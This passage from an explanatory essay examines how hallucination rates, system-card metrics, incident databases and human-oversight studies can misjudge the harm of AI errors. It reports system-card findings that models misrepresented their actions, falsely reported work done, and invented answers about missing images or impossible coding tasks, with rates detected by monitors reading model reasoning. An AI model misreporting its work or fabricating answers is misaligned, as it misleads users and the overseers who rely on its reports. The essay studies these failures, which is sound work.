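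OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that August's update, shows how an average can mislead about high-stakes questions. The larger model, Sol, had error rates about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts: high-stakes (medical, legal and financial), user-flagged and ordinary factual ones. The smaller model, Luna, had rates over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the other two sets, so its results on ordinary factual questions understate its improvement on high-stakes ones.

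In this case the average understated the improvement where it mattered most.

### Invented answers about missing images

OpenAI's records diverge most clearly on what it calls deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. The category includes false reports of work done as well as invented facts and citations, so its rate is not a hallucination rate. OpenAI estimated the rate by using monitors to examine the model's written reasoning in samples of traffic. The table compares two successive models.

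| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Traffic of a kind that had caused deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict instructions about the answer's format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, looser instructions | 34.1% | 54% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In the missing-image tests, the model gets a question about a chart but no chart. GPT-5.2 Thinking usually made up an answer. OpenAI attributes part of the increase in made-up answers to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the image is missing. But the rate also rose under looser instructions.

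The overall rate in production traffic can fall while this failure gets worse, because missing images are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involved an image that failed to upload, the increase from 34.3% to 88.8% would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate, which fell by 6.1 points. An invented answer about a missing scan or medicine label could be a severe error, but OpenAI did not grade these answers by severity.

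OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking on impossible tasks, including requests with essential content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The model then answered questions about missing images 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. Two releases later, the rate was back near o3's level, at least under strict instructions. OpenAI had by then split the test into two versions, so the figures may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that a later round of training can undo a targeted fix and that the average hallucination rate won't show it.

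OpenAI also found more cases of invented facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 Thinking on representative prompts, but it suspects false alarms. It removes identifying details from conversations before testing, which may have made some answers look invented. Removing such details can also cause a model to fill the gaps with guesses, as the study of emergency visit summaries found.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports separate tests for factual hallucinations and input hallucinations. The model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. This compares only Claude models, so it can't show whether they make fewer errors in use than OpenAI's models. Comparisons between companies still rely on shared benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience.

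### Why incident counts can rise as models improve

Public incident records have the opposite weakness from developers' measurements. They show what an error did, but not how common it was. The number of incidents on record is roughly

uses × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches in time × share of those that someone records

The number of recorded errors can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers and litigants prepare one million court filings with a chatbot in one year and four million the next, and the share with an invented citation halves, from 1% to 0.5%. The number of filings with an invented citation still doubles, from 10,000 to 20,000. If courts also become more alert, and the share of these filings that ends up on record rises from 1% to 2%, the number on record quadruples, from 100 to 400.

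The best-known record is a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It lists court decisions that found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It had about 120 entries in May 2025 and several hundred by the end of that year. The database omits invented citations that nobody noticed or that courts didn't mention, and there is no reliable count of filings written with AI from which to calculate an error rate. The growth shows that the problem persists, but it could have occurred whether models were inventing citations more often, less often or equally often.

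In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the first entries, the harm depended heavily on what people did. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over an alleged injury on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed it. The reply cited several court decisions that did not exist.

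Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written as if it were the opinions. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He also dismissed Mata's case because it was filed after the deadline, as Avianca had argued.

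An invented court case is about as false as an error can be, but a search of any legal database would have exposed it within minutes. The judge stressed that the lawyers had stood by the opinions after others questioned them. The outcome was severe partly because of the model's error and partly because the lawyers repeatedly failed to check it.

In a medical case report from August 2025, the error that did the harm may not have been a false statement. The physicians Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

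The physicians never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not establish what answers he had received. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. A grader who checked each claim might therefore find no errors in such an answer, and the case would not raise a hallucination rate.

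One report can't show how often this happens, but it does show that advice can cause serious harm in a way that a count of false claims would miss. Omissions posed a similar problem in the studies of clinical summaries.

### When most alarms are false

An error rate that sounds low can also be far too high for a particular job. Kucharski's *Small hallucinations, big problems* gives the example of using language models to search news reports for a rare event, such as an emerging crisis. Suppose the event appears in one of every 1,000 reports and the tool is wrong 1% of the time, whether or not the event is there.

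| In 100,000 reports | Reports | Tool raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Event present | 100 | 99 |
| Event absent | 99,900 | 999 |

The tool classifies 99% of reports correctly, but 999 of its 1,098 alarms, about ten in eleven, are false. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how rare the event is as well as on the tool's error rate.

If the tool's false-alarm rate were ten times lower, at 0.1%, there would still be about 100 false alarms and 99 real ones, so about half the alarms would be wrong. If the event were present in only one report in 10,000, the improved tool would again be wrong in about ten of every eleven alarms.

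Kucharski bases the 1% on a leaderboard that measures how often models make something up when they summarize short documents. The rate may be higher for news reports, which are messier than the leaderboard's documents. But most invented details in a summary would have nothing to do with a particular crisis, so a model that hallucinates in 1% of its summaries might raise a false alarm about that crisis much less often. A user would have to measure the false-alarm rate on the actual task.

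False alarms also take time to check. A person can open each report to see whether the event is there, but Kucharski points out that someone who tracks many rare events would spend much of the day doing this and could lose whatever time the tool had saved. They might be tempted to check less carefully, and may then dismiss the one genuine alarm in eleven along with the ten false ones.

### Whether people keep checking

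The harm from a model's errors depends on how many of them people catch. If people check less as a model improves, each remaining error will do more harm on average, so a lower error rate will improve safety less than it appears to.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability varied, they caught about 82%. The level of reliability mattered less in this experiment than whether it was constant. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo later tested automation that failed much more rarely, and found that people monitored it less well as its reliability rose.

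Rarity makes errors harder to spot, even when people aren't relying on a machine. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

The total number of misses still fell. In 1,000 images, missing 7% of 500 tools means 35 misses, while missing 30% of ten tools means three. If the same pattern held for language models, people would overlook a larger share of errors as errors got rarer, but fewer errors in total. Careless checking would cancel out an improvement only if the share of errors people overlook grew as fast as the error rate fell.

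A model with a lower error rate can let more errors through if people stop checking its answers. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and a pharmacist who checks every answer catches nine errors in ten, so errors get through in 0.5% of cases. A better model gets only 1% wrong, and the pharmacist decides that it no longer needs checking. Errors now get through in 1% of cases, twice as many as before. If the better model's errors are also plausible and hard to notice, even a pharmacist who keeps checking will catch a smaller share of them.

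Trials with doctors show that faulty advice can make their diagnoses less accurate. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without help, about 73% of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. With predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce the drop. The study used an image model, but people using a language model also have to decide whether to believe its output.

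In a 2025 trial in Pakistan led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the physicians who saw only sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

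The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the gap combines the harm from bad recommendations with the loss of good ones. The trial also did not vary how often the model was wrong. Half the recommendations contained errors, which should have been a fairly strong warning, but trained physicians still followed some of the wrong ones. Doctors would have no such warning in a hospital where the model had been right for the previous 500 patients, and no trial described here has tested them under those conditions.

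To keep staff alert, airport screening machines sometimes insert images of fake weapons among the real bags. Staff then see threats more often than passengers carry them, and supervisors learn how many they miss. A hospital could similarly put known errors into some of the drafts that its staff review. This would measure how many severe errors staff miss, which neither a developer's error rate nor an incident count measures, but the hospital would need to be certain that every planted error was removed before a draft reached a patient's record.
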